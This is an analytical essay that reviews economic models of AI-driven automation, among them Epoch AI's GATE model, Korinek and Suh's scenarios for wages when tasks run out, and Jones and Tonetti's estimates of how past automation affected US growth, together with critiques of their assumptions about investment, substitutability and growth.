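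- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never find other work.

With all three switched on, growth is 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the fastest growth in East Asian economies in the twentieth century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

The 12 percent figure is a weaker test of investors' doubts than it seems. Investors in that run start out thinking AI is equally likely to stop at 30 percent of tasks or to automate them all, and they become certain of full automation once the share passes 30 percent. By 40 percent, their earlier doubts have delayed some investment but no longer restrain it. The rule about displaced workers probably matters more. If those workers stay idle, the seven-point rise that gave 20 percent growth in the earlier example gives only about 12 percent.

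GATE's numerical methods are another reason for caution. About a year after the model's release, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* described it as having more than forty parameters, a clunky solver, and add-ons that can make the simulation especially unstable. The software does check its answers, for example by testing whether a much simpler investment plan would have done better.

Benzell and Fradkin could not make the model's economy grow slowly. Even with the most pessimistic settings the website allowed, growth reached 10 percent a year by 2030. Benzell argued that a model should at least allow for AI not taking off, even if its makers think a takeoff is likely. Potlogea and Ho reasonably reply that adding bottlenecks until the numbers look normal would force the model to produce a preferred answer. But the permitted ranges also affect the result. If they exclude slow growth,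 finding fast growth throughout them is weak evidence that fast growth is likely.

### A fifth of world output in the first year

According to the announcement of *GATE*, the planner devotes about 20 percent of world output to AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, as soon as the simulation starts. Epoch AI gives this as an example of the model's unrealistic predictions. Potlogea and Ho later put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced for their Stargate data centres.

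The planner spends so much because full automation would let AI do all the work for which people worldwide now earn about $50 trillion a year. Heavy spending can pay for itself if it brings full automation forward by even a few years. The planner also collects the entire benefit on behalf of everyone, faces no regulators or rival governments, and by default is certain that full automation will come.

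Real investors have none of these advantages, but relaxing the assumptions only partly explains why they invest less than the model predicts. The research friction barely changes investment in the first year. Adding doubts about how far automation can go lowers first-year investment from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, still far more than investors have ever spent. Potlogea and Ho suggest other explanations, including fear of future taxes and the unknown cost of automating physical work, but could not identify the main one.

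They nevertheless take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Golub gives a reason to doubt this. AI research can spread useful knowledge that its developers are not paid for, but it can also create dangers they do not pay for, such as uncontrolled weapons or political instability. GATE includes only the benefits, so its results cannot show whether society would gain from more spending. Benzell and Fradkin also point to waste, because competing laboratories each train their own models, whereas GATE's planner trains one. Benzell would therefore divide the training compute by five, though compute grows so fast that this might delay the model's results by only a year.

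The investment problem also affects the growth figures. In the default run, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. If actual investment is much lower than the planner's, AI automates tasks more slowly, and growth at 30 or 40 percent automation is lower. GATE is therefore more useful for showing how automation, investment and growth reinforce one another than for predicting the growth rate at a given level of automation.

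### Why the simulation becomes unreliable at full automation

Epoch AI says in GATE's documentation that the model focuses on the period before full automation and is "likely to make poor predictions" about what happens close to full automation and afterwards.

In GATE, the main benefit of training is that it raises the share of tasks that are automated, so once that share reaches 100 percent, the compute that the planner devotes to training falls to zero. In reality, developers would probably have reasons to go on training better systems. Ending training also frees compute for running AI. If training had been using half of the total, the number of AI workers would double, giving output a one-off boost that results purely from how Epoch AI defined the task list.

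The equations imply that more training remains useful for a while after AI can do every task. AI becomes *able* to do every task when its actual training compute reaches about 10³⁴ FLOP, because longer thinking can make up for a 300-fold shortfall in training. But one AI worker on the hardest task then needs 10²⁹ FLOP a year, ten times the compute that the whole world had for running AI at the start. Further training lowers this requirement until training compute reaches 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP. An economy can therefore count as fully automated in GATE while people still do the hardest work because they are cheaper.

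The solver's approximation also causes difficulty near full automation. It divides the continuous range of tasks into 20 steps when assigning AI workers and 100 when assigning people. The final 1 percent of tasks is therefore a single step for human labour, although output at that point depends heavily on exactly what share of tasks remains to be automated.

#### Abilities beyond the human range

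In GATE, an AI worker is equivalent to a human worker. More compute adds more AI workers, and better training lets them do more human tasks, but neither lets them do tasks that no person could do. Epoch AI acknowledges in its documentation that such tasks may exist and be valuable, which would be one reason to keep training.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought this omission undermined the model. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, a review that took about three hours and skipped some sections, Greenblatt objected to "fatal assumptions" that effectively ignored superhuman speed and quality. Very capable AI might build chip factories much faster than people, or find a way to make computers without today's supply chain. Greenblatt could not see how GATE allowed for either possibility or for AI getting better at research as its training improves.

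The equations largely support this. Research progress in GATE depends on how much the planner spends, and a dollar has the same effect whether it pays for a human researcher or a superhuman AI. Spending ten times as much speeds up progress by only 38 percent, partly because Epoch AI assumes that much of the money goes into higher prices for research inputs. That assumption makes sense when good researchers are scarce, but much less sense once they are AIs that developers can copy. Greenblatt reported that even the website's 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than the takeoff Greenblatt considered most likely.

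Epoch AI does not dispute that GATE leaves out a rapid cycle of AI improving its own software. Potlogea and Ho write that the model's equations allow software to improve by several factors of ten in a year only if the whole economy grows at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 percent a year.

#### A fixed list and constant technology

GATE's task list never changes, so the automated share can reach 100 percent and stay there. Golub thought new tasks seemed very relevant to any discussion of full automation, and gave the example of people taking part in trials of drugs that AI has developed. If new work for people keeps appearing, the economy may never enter the period after full automation, which GATE describes poorly.

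Golub's main reservation about how GATE models the period leading up to full automation was that ρ also stays fixed. AI that starts out doing routine work may make experienced employees more valuable, then later supervise or replace them. A constant ρ cannot capture this change, and Golub suspected that many of the model's qualitative predictions might not hold if the model allowed for it. Golub still considered GATE an impressive achievement and recommended publication.

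Technology outside AI does not advance either. AI hardware and software improve, but medicine, materials and farming methods stay as they were in 2025, however many AI workers there are. Epoch AI made this choice partly for mathematical convenience. If AI also improved general technology, growth could accelerate without limit under many settings, and the planner would have to compare plans that all led to unbounded consumption. Epoch AI acknowledges that the omission may make *GATE*'s estimates of AI's effect too conservative.

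#### Workers without bodies

Leaving out robots has the opposite effect. GATE's tasks include physical work, but its AI workers need only compute. On the default settings, an AI worker on the hardest task requires chips worth about $1 million in 2025. If hardware and software both reached their ceilings, the same worker would require a tenth of a cent's worth. That might be a reasonable cost for an AI accountant, but an AI bricklayer would also need robotic arms, whose cost the model doesn't include.

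Epoch AI left robots out of GATE because there are no good measurements of the value of physical tasks or of how well robots would perform them. The omission matters least while AI is automating office work and most near full automation, when the remaining tasks are likely to be physical. It also makes GATE's date for full automation too early, because that date depends only on training compute. This omission makes growth after automation too fast, while some others make it too slow, so it is unclear whether GATE overestimates or underestimates that growth overall.

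### The growth plateau

After full automation, growth in GATE approaches a constant rate, as in an AK model where K is chips and ordinary capital combined. When μ is 0, the weights on labour and capital sum to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles output. The return on investment therefore does not fall as the economy grows, and the planner has no reason to change the share of output it invests.

The rate itself follows from the planner's preferences. Consumption per person grows at

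g = (r − β) / η

where r is the yearly return on investment after wear and tear. The discount rate β is 5 percent by default. The default for η, which measures how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption as they get richer, is 1.45. A return of 20 percent would give growth of about 10 percent a year. Growth of 30 percent would require a return of nearly 49 percent.

The return depends partly on how quickly the world can add chips, so the assumed steepness of chip costs matters. Expanding the stock by 30 percent a year multiplies the cost of chips by 2.7 if the steepness is 3, and by 8.4 if it is 5. Nobody has measured how fast a fully automated chip industry could expand. Golub's only real disagreement with Epoch AI is about labour, which GATE treats as something the planner accumulates. Golub points out that an AI worker is a program that users switch on and off. Ideas and specialised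 equipment accumulate instead, so the growth rate after automation depends on how easily an economy can produce them.

While hardware and software are still improving, a dollar spent on chips buys more AI labour each year, and growth can stay above the long-run rate. Growth slows as hardware and software approach their ceilings. Even the long-run rate would not last forever, because waste heat limits the number of AI workers. With the best possible software, the limit is about 2 × 10¹⁸ even if they all do the hardest task, or more than 500 million for every human worker today. Effective labour growing at 30 percent a year from today's level would take nearly 80 years to reach that limit. After that, only ordinary capital could increase, and diminishing returns would set in again.

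The plateau also depends on two settings. One is μ, the weight on land or other fixed inputs. If μ is 0.3, a thousandfold increase in chips and capital raises output only 126-fold, so output per machine falls to an eighth of its earlier level. With any μ above zero, growth eventually fades once efficiency stops improving. Benzell and Fradkin think even a positive μ understates the problem, because the formula gives the fixed input a constant share of income. They expect scarce things such as beachfront property to take a growing share as everything else becomes plentiful.

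The other setting is the highest share of tasks that AI can ever automate, which users can cap at 80 percent, for instance. According to Epoch AI's documentation, results up to full automation are broadly similar as long as the cap is high enough. Long-run results are very different, because with a fifth of tasks left to people and no other technological progress, output can grow no faster than the human workforce, which grows 0.25 percent a year by default.

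Epoch AI is cautious about the plateau for a different reason. *GATE* says that models in which growth comes only from accumulating inputs often predict a plateau. It proposes testing whether this prediction still holds when AI can also produce new ideas outside its own hardware and software. If those ideas raise total factor productivity, growth need not level off.

That test requires a different version of the model. In its review of the previous year's work, Epoch AI (2026) called GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knew of, but did not mention a second version. Its list of further work still included calibrating the model to real-world data and adjusting its equations to produce realistic predictions.

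## Korinek and Suh: does the list of tasks ever run out?

Davidson's model and GATE both contain a hardest task, so machines that keep improving can eventually do every task. Nobody knows whether human work has a hardest task. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) works out what would happen to output and wages if it does and if it doesn't. If it does, wages collapse shortly before machines can do every task. Otherwise, wages can rise forever, but only if automation is slow enough for investment in machines to keep up.

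### Ordering tasks by complexity

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh break work into "atomistic" tasks, which are much smaller than the duties in a job description. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and reading students' expressions. They rank these tasks by complexity, which they prefer to measure as the amount of computation a machine needs. This ranking often differs from how hard people find the work. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet takes a machine almost no computation, while walking over uneven ground takes a lot.

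In Korinek and Suh's model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do the tasks above it. That level rises at a constant exponential rate regardless of wages, as computing power has. How quickly the automated share of tasks rises depends on how many tasks there are at each level of complexity.

In the bounded case, human tasks have a maximum complexity, which the frontier passes on a definite date. GATE's straight line from compute to automation is an example. In the unbounded case, complexity follows a Pareto distribution, whose tail thins out but never ends. Each doubling of the frontier then automates the same fraction of the remaining tasks, and that fraction is smaller when the tail is thicker.

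### How wages can fall before full automation

Automation raises wages at first, because workers who concentrate on fewer tasks, with machines doing the rest, produce more. But it also crowds them into an ever smaller part of the list. Korinek and Suh show that labour stops being scarce when the automated share f reaches

f = K / (K + L)

where K is capital and L is labour, measured so that a unit of either does the same amount of work. With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 percent. Beyond it, the remaining tasks cannot usefully occupy everyone, so some people do work that machines also do, and all workers earn only what a machine earns.

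The elasticity σ affects how far wages fall but not the threshold. In an example with ten units of capital per worker and a σ of 0.2, wages rise until machines do about 83 percent of tasks, then fall by about 85 percent by the time the automated share reaches 91 percent.

In Korinek and Suh's model, wages cannot fall below the output of one machine, which is also what a worker would produce with no machines. In Susskind's *A Model of Technological Unemployment* (2017), by contrast, a new type of capital gradually drives people out of every task and wages decline to zero. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) gives a reason for more optimism. If machines are much better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others, people can specialise in the second group and gain from trade. Korinek and Suh rule out this gain by assuming that people and machines are equally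 productive at every task machines can do.

### The race between automation and capital

More capital raises the threshold, so investment can postpone or prevent the fall in wages. Korinek and Suh set σ to 0.5 in their simulations and assume that a fully automated economy produces output worth half its capital stock each year, while a tenth of the capital wears out. Given their assumptions about how people value future consumption, capital can grow by 18 percent a year in the long run. The growth rates below apply when the list of tasks never ends.

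| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Long-run growth of output | Long-run growth of wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% |
| 12% | 18% | 12% |
| 15% | 18% | 6% |
| More than 18% | 18% | None, after a fall to the floor |

Up to 9 percent, automation limits growth, so faster automation benefits everyone. Above 9 percent, capital limits growth, and faster automation only makes labour less scarce. At 12 or 15 percent, wages rise more slowly than output, so labour's share of income approaches zero even as workers get richer. (Korinek and Suh state that the share approaches one in this range, but their own growth rates imply the opposite.)

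Korinek and Suh give slow automation as the condition for rising wages in one version of their abstract and a thick tail in another. Both matter because the first column of the table depends on the thickness of the tail and the speed of the frontier together. When they wrote, the compute in leading AI systems was doubling about every six months. If the frontier rose that fast, wages would keep growing only if each tenfold advance automated less than 26 percent of the remaining tasks. Growth of 2 percent a year would require a much thicker tail, with each tenfold advance automating only 1.6 percent of the remaining tasks.

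If the list of tasks does end, capital accumulation always falls behind automation. Suppose the number of remaining tasks falls steadily to zero over twenty years. Machines take over 5 percent of the remaining tasks in the first year, but 10 percent a year when ten years are left and 20 percent when five are left. Because this rate rises without limit, no amount of saving can make capital grow fast enough to keep up.

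Korinek and Suh's equations also give an upper limit on wages in an economy that could instantly build all the capital it wanted. With their parameters, wages would reach about ten times their starting level at 90 percent automation and 800 times at 99 percent, then drop to about a third of the starting level at 100 percent. Reaching the 99 percent figure would require about 1,900 times the initial capital stock, which would take more than forty years to build at 18 percent growth. An economy that automates everything in twenty years would have far too little capital to reach that wage.

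### Four simulated futures

Korinek and Suh based their dates for full automation on a remark by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in May 2023 that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years.

| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year without reaching zero | Grows about 2% a year | Rise almost as fast as output |
| Baseline AGI | Reach zero after 20 years | Growth settles at 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse before full automation |
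| Aggressive AGI | Reach zero after 5 years | Takes off sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink quickly, then slowly, without reaching zero | Grows quickly until the remaining tasks limit it again | Collapse early, then start to recover around year 9 |

The last scenario is the closest to cognitive automation. Within a few years, AI takes over many tasks, perhaps most office work, but a long tail of harder tasks remains. Wages collapse because there is too little capital for so much automation. Once investment catches up, labour becomes scarce again and wages start rising again.

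Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, compares the 18 percent with thirteen other forecasts. Except for GATE's, none of them exceeds 3 percentage points of added annual growth. In Korinek and Suh's two AGI scenarios, wages end up about 64 percent below their starting level. Cunningham reports an 85 percent fall for the baseline AGI scenario, but that number comes from their earlier example with a fixed capital stock.

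I put little weight on the 18 percent. Like any AK growth rate, it depends on assumed values for reinvestment and the output of machines, not on the complexity of tasks. Korinek and Suh's values imply that people reinvest 56 percent of output. If they reinvested 25 percent, the same economy would grow by 2.5 percent a year, little faster than the United States has grown historically.

The wage paths also depend on the simplifying assumptions that technology outside automation stays constant and that workers are identical. The first assumption keeps the wage floor constant. If AI also speeds up research, the floor rises, and wages can recover after the collapse even though machines do everything. In an extension where workers differ in the most complex task they can do, a shrinking minority earns ever higher wages, while everyone else's wage equals the return on a machine.

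Korinek and Suh also consider a government that slows automation to protect wages. In the baseline AGI scenario, it would start slowing automation after year 14, and wages would then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. Little output would be lost at first, but eventually the economy would produce only a small fraction of what full automation would have made possible.

### When something other than labour is scarce

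An endless list of tasks protects wages only if capital can keep growing. Korinek and Suh add a fixed input, such as minerals, with a 10 percent weight in output. As with land in GATE, the return on machines falls as they accumulate. At a return of 14 percent a year, which just covers wear and tear and people's preference for consuming now rather than later, people stop adding to the stock of machines and growth stops.

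But automation continues and eventually overtakes the stalled capital stock. In a simulation where machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, wages peak after about 10 years and fall to the level of machines' earnings after 25, even though some tasks always need people.

A scarce input could end growth soon after full automation or only after an enormous expansion, depending on how profitable machines are when full automation arrives. If they return 20 percent a year at that point, the stock of machines can grow about 35-fold before the return falls to 14 percent. If they return 45 percent, it can grow about 120,000-fold.

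### Is human work bounded?

Korinek and Suh base the case for a bounded list on the human brain's finite computing capacity, which implies that the tasks it can do have finite complexity. This is a good reason to think that a limit exists, but it gives little indication of where the limit lies for machines. They say that a computer does arithmetic in a single operation, while a brain needs the equivalent of billions. Other tasks might be far harder for machines than for brains, and a limit far above today's frontier would make no practical difference for decades.

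Kohler's blog post *Will we ever run out of new jobs?* questions whether complexity is the right measure. Economic forecasting may be endlessly complex, but people do it imperfectly too. An AI would replace human forecasters once it did the job better for the price, long before it could do it perfectly.

The historical argument against a bounded list is that new tasks keep appearing. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that people have an advantage in new and complex tasks, and that horses had no such advantage when engines replaced them. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026), Autor, Chin and colleagues measured how common new work is by matching workers' descriptions of their jobs to the Census Bureau's list of job titles. Between 2011 and 2023, 18.3 percent of US workers held jobs with titles added since 1970. In 1950, 7.2 percent held jobs with titles added since 1930. Both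 figures come to about 3.6 percent of employment per decade, though new job titles do not gain workers at a steady pace.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs recombine old tasks. A prompt engineer defines a goal, writes an instruction, reads the result and decides whether to try again, and people did all of these things before generative AI existed. On this view, the census evidence shows that the list of *jobs* keeps growing, which is compatible with a fixed list of atomistic tasks that make up those jobs. The reply is persuasive if machines that can do each part of a job can also do the combination. That isn't obvious, because coordinating the parts may be the hardest task in the job.

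Kohler argues that the outcome depends on whether people or AI learn new work faster. If AI needs large amounts of human data on each new task, people can keep moving to the next one before machines catch up. But if AI learns new tasks as quickly and as well as people, at no greater cost, it can take over each one as soon as it appears. Hodge (2025) includes this possibility in a task model by dropping Acemoglu and Restrepo's assumption that people do new tasks first.

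Earnings data fit the idea that workers are paid more while a job is new. Autor and colleagues found that workers in jobs introduced between 2000 and 2018 earned about 5 percent more than similar workers in jobs that existed by 1970. The premium was under 2 percent for jobs from the 1980s and 1990s, and had disappeared for those from the 1970s. One explanation is that the skills became less scarce as more people learned them, although the newest jobs may simply be better paid. If scarcity explains the premium, AI that learned the same skills within months would leave people little time to earn it.

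How much new tasks protect workers depends on how many of them go to people. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labour's share of income settles at about 40 percent without new tasks and about 60 percent when new tasks fully offset automation. The strength of this offset is an assumption, so the simulation cannot show which result is more likely. Forethought adds that in Acemoglu and Restrepo's own model, labour's share falls towards zero if automation goes far enough.

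For centuries, new tasks went to people by default because only people could learn unfamiliar work. The historical record is therefore weak evidence about what happens after cognitive automation.

### What past data reveal about the tail

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek says the scenarios differ mainly in their distribution of task complexity. Forecasters can observe only the part of that distribution that machines have already reached.

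If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year, the list never runs out. If they instead take over 1 percent of the initial list every year, they finish it in a century. After 20 years, people would still do 82 percent of the initial tasks in the first case and 80 percent in the second, and nobody has a measure of automation precise enough to tell the two apart. Even for job titles, which are much easier to observe than tasks, older methods put about a third of US workers in new work, while Autor and colleagues counted fewer than a fifth.

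Income data are not much more helpful for telling whether the tasks will run out. Labour's share of US income has fallen by about 6 percentage points since the early 2000s, but a small decline also occurs in the business-as-usual scenario. A sudden collapse in wages wouldn't settle the question either, because wages fall early both when AI is about to automate all the tasks and when a long tail of human work remains.

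The tail could also change as the economy approaches it. In Korinek and Suh's model, the frontier rises at the same pace whatever people earn, but Nottingham points out in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* that high wages give firms a reason to automate the remaining work. If people become very expensive in the last few tasks, developers will direct their research at those tasks. A tail that looked thick while AI companies had easier work to automate could then thin quickly.

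## Jones and Tonetti: growth when some tasks still need people

Korinek and Suh showed that wages and growth depend on how many hard tasks remain for people, which nobody can observe in advance. The growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti instead estimate how quickly machines have taken over tasks in the United States since 1950, and how much growth this produced. They then simulate the same process into the future. If the historical pattern continues, AI speeds up growth so slowly that income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend.

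The numbers have changed from draft to draft. Jones and Tonetti called their January 2026 version "very preliminary", and in the March version they still warned that the numbers may change. Jones presented revised simulations in May, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued the latest version, *Past Automation and Future AI*, on 23 November. The figures below come from the March version unless another date is given.

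### How much automation added to growth

In the model, firms do each task with whichever is cheaper, machines or people. Both get better at their tasks over time, usually at different speeds. Jones and Tonetti show that growth in total factor productivity then has two parts:

productivity growth = b + s × m

Here b is the growth that would occur if machines improved only as fast as people, m is how much faster machines improve than people, and s is capital's share of income. In US private business between 1950 and 2023, productivity grew 1.2 percent a year and s averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti estimate b at about −0.1 percent and m at 3.6 percentage points, so faster-improving machines account for all the growth.

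Their estimate of b depends on how fast machines have been taking over tasks. As they do, workers concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises the measured productivity of labour even if nobody gets better at anything. That measure grew by 2.3 percent a year. If machines took over 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, the concentration of workers explains about 2.4 points of growth when σ is 0.3. This leaves roughly nothing for people's own improvement and all other sources of productivity. (The official statistics already remove the effect of better education.)

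No statistical agency records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate it. They had the tool list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector, all of which people could in principle do and which already existed decades ago. They also had it classify whether machines did each task in a given decade, splitting partly automated tasks into smaller ones. The estimated automated share for private business was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023.

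GATE starts in 2025 with only 10 percent of tasks automated. Jones and Tonetti's share measures something different, because they count every kind of machine, including combine harvesters, and use a list of tasks that goes back to 1950.

Jones and Tonetti measure how much automation mattered by imagining that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over another task. Spending on the tasks already automated would have shrunk as those tasks became cheap, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of reaching 42 percent. Better machines would then have added very little to growth, and at least 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened.

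| Sector | Automation frozen in | Growth lost if σ = 0.1 | If σ = 0.3 | If σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
| Software | 1987 | 25% | 50% | 95% |
| Computers | 1987 | 14% | 20% | 30% |

These are all minimum estimates. A loss above 100 percent means productivity would have fallen. Private business loses more than most of its parts mainly because its freeze starts 37 years earlier, which gives the losses more time to build up.

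By a different definition, which counts only the switch from worker to machine, automation contributed nothing to growth. Firms switch when a machine becomes just as cheap as a worker, so the switch saves no money. The gains come later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti compare this with asking how much growth came from new companies such as Apple, where the answer depends on how long a company counts as new.

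The 87 percent depends on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate, which Jones and Tonetti admitted in January was the weakest part of their results. Their robustness checks show that if the true rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between machines' and people's improvement falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and almost none of the 87 percent remains as a guaranteed loss. The experiment also assumes that inventors would have improved the old machines just as quickly even though nobody could use machines for anything new. They would probably have worked on something else.

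Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate tasks with above-average labour costs first. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work that is hard for people is often easy for machines, and vice versa. Korinek and Suh's ranking of tasks shows the same pattern. The assumption is plausible and could be tested.

### The evidence on σ

Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3, well below the 0.5 to 0.67 used in the models described so far. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), those values draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the whole economy. That paper uses GATE's value as its central one but allows anything from 0 to 0.83.

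Jones and Tonetti think such estimates are too high to describe substitution between tasks. When wages rise, firms can buy more of the output of tasks that machines already do, or they can give machines new tasks. Estimates for the whole economy include both responses, while σ describes only the first, so the estimates set an upper limit on σ. They cite a review of many studies with a mean estimate of 0.3, and two more recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7.

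The argument is a good reason to prefer a σ below the whole-economy estimates, but it doesn't determine how far below.

Spending on computers also suggests that σ is below 1. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet computers' share of income in US private business rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3 percent.

The computer data cannot show whether σ is closer to 0.3 or 0.6, because computers have also taken over new tasks. With σ at 0.3 and a fixed set of tasks, doubling the amount of computing would cut spending on it to a fifth, relative to spending on everything else. Computing power has doubled many times since 2000, while its income share has fallen by less than a third. New uses must have offset most of the decline that would have occurred with a fixed set of tasks.

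### Unlimited cognitive work

Labour receives about two thirds of US GDP. Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this, or about a third of GDP, pays for cognitive tasks, and that AI suddenly does all of these tasks in unlimited quantities. GDP then rises by only about 18 percent (19 percent without their rounding). The same calculation for software, which makes up 2 percent of GDP, gives a gain of less than 1 percent.

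This is the task function's formula for unlimited automation, applied to shares of GDP. It holds everything else constant, so the people who used to do cognitive work stay idle. The table adds a case that starts with equal numbers of cognitive and physical workers, in which all the cognitive workers move to physical jobs and do them as well as the people already there.

| σ | GDP if displaced workers stay idle | GDP if they all move |
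|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.11 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 4.7 times |

Moving the workers raises the gain at a σ of 0.3 from 19 to 48 percent. If investors also doubled the capital stock, GDP would reach 2.4 times its old level. The 18 percent therefore illustrates well how weak links limit growth in the short run, but it understates what an economy could gain from cognitive automation over decades, as people retrain and firms build capital.

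A later version of the calculation gives almost the same result. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), a blog post about Jones's article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, reports a gain of 19 percent from replacing all cognitive labour, which is assumed to make up 50 percent of inputs. The formula also gives 19 percent if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor found in the mid-2026 version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. If σ were 0.3, the gain would be 35 percent.

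Radiology shows how weak links work within a single job. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones recalls Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they are better paid, because they do much more than read scans. Uber drivers may be less fortunate, since a self-driving car does their whole job.

### Two simulated futures

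To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti model an economy that spends part of its output on research. The research produces ideas that improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines become the cheaper choice for more tasks. Output then rises and pays for more research. This feedback makes growth accelerate, while the tasks that still need people slow it down.

Jones and Tonetti run the simulation twice, changing mainly how quickly ideas improve machines. The first run uses data from US private business as a whole, where machines have improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The second assumes that every industry behaves like the computer sector, where the gap has been 9.5 percentage points.

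| Result | Historical pattern continues | Whole economy behaves like the computer sector |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% a year by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Infinite income | Not before 2100 | Before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Infinite income is impossible, so by the date in the last row the equations no longer describe a real economy. Their results before that point still show that growth can accelerate enormously once few weak links remain.

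Revisions have barely changed the slow simulation. Income in 2060 was 19 percent above trend in the January draft, 13 percent in the March draft and 15 percent in Jones's May slides. The fast simulation has become faster. Jones calls it "Moore's Law Everywhere" in the May slides, and growth there reaches 13 percent in 2040.

The dates in the fast simulation are probably too early even on its own assumptions. Growth in the simulation jumps to 4.2 percent in about 2020, which did not happen. If the economy started today to behave like the computer sector, growth would reach 10 percent in the late 2040s. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect a mixture of both.

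### Three endings that look alike for decades

Each simulation has three versions, which differ only in what happens to the hardest tasks.

If some tasks can never be automated, output eventually depends only on the people who do them. Machines supply everything else so cheaply that capital's share of income falls towards zero. Growth in income per person slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5 percent a year. They chose that number by introspection, suggesting that a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than in 1950.

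If machines can eventually do every task, capital's share rises to 100 percent and the economy turns into the AK economy described earlier. Because the machines also keep improving, growth explodes.

In the intermediate version, people always do some tasks, but their share of them shrinks towards zero. Capital's share of income stays close to its present level of about two fifths. Whether growth explodes depends on how strongly output and research feed back into each other.

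With the historical calibration, income follows almost the same path in all three versions for the next 75 years, because the hardest tasks make little difference while people still do many easier ones. By ChatGPT's count, people did 19 percent of tasks in 2023, and in the version with permanent human work they keep about 3 percent. If the human share shrank at the historical rate of 1.7 percent a year, it would take almost 110 years to fall from 19 to 3 percent, or 44 years at the computer sector's rate of 4.2 percent. Automation speeds up in both simulations, so the income paths diverge somewhat sooner than that, but economists still could not tell from the next few decades of growth figures which path the economy was on.

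Jones and Tonetti summarise the feedback in the intermediate version with a number Φ. If total output grows by 1 percent, it pays for enough research and machinery to raise output per person by Φ percent. When Φ is below 1, growth per person settles at

g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1 percent a year. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. The computer calibration has a Φ of about 2. The historical one has a Φ of 0.95, which gives a long-run growth rate of 19 percent a year, though the economy would take centuries to approach it.

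The 19 percent figure is extremely sensitive to Φ. A Φ of 0.9 would give 9 percent, and a Φ of 0.8 only 4 percent, while a Φ above 1 would produce explosive growth. The March draft calculates Φ from a long-run capital share of 36 percent, but its formula gives 41 percent with the parameters it lists, which raises Φ to about 1.13. Jones and Tonetti's data therefore support slow acceleration over the next few decades much better than they support any particular growth rate after that.

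### An economy stuck at 95 percent

A simpler example shows how much a few human tasks can limit growth. Suppose people do all the work in an economy and every task is equally important. Machines then take over 95 percent of the tasks and can do them in unlimited quantities, but the other 5 percent can never be automated.

| σ | Output if freed workers stay idle | Output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
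|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 times | 42 times |
| 0.3 | 3.6 times | 72 times |
| 0.5 | 20 times | 400 times |
| 0.61 | 100 times | 2,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti's text gives the formula behind the 3.6-fold gain. But workers in their simulation move freely between tasks, and with that assumption their equation for labour productivity gives a 72-fold gain. Over forty years, these gains amount to growth of 3.3 percent and 11 percent a year, respectively.

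The American economy is somewhere in between, because machines already do most of the tasks on the 1950 list. If the human share fell from 19 to 5 percent with σ at 0.3, and machines became unlimited on the rest, their equations imply that output per worker would rise about 8.5-fold. Over forty years, that is 5.5 percent growth a year, nearly three times the historical rate. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people improve, which is a guess of 0.5 percent a year.

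### Whether AI breaks the historical pattern

The economic record supports Jones and Tonetti's caution. Electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet all automated work, and some also made research easier, but US growth stayed near 2 percent. Jones suggests that growth might have slowed without such inventions. Critics of Jones and Tonetti mostly accept the accounting but doubt that AI will resemble earlier machines.

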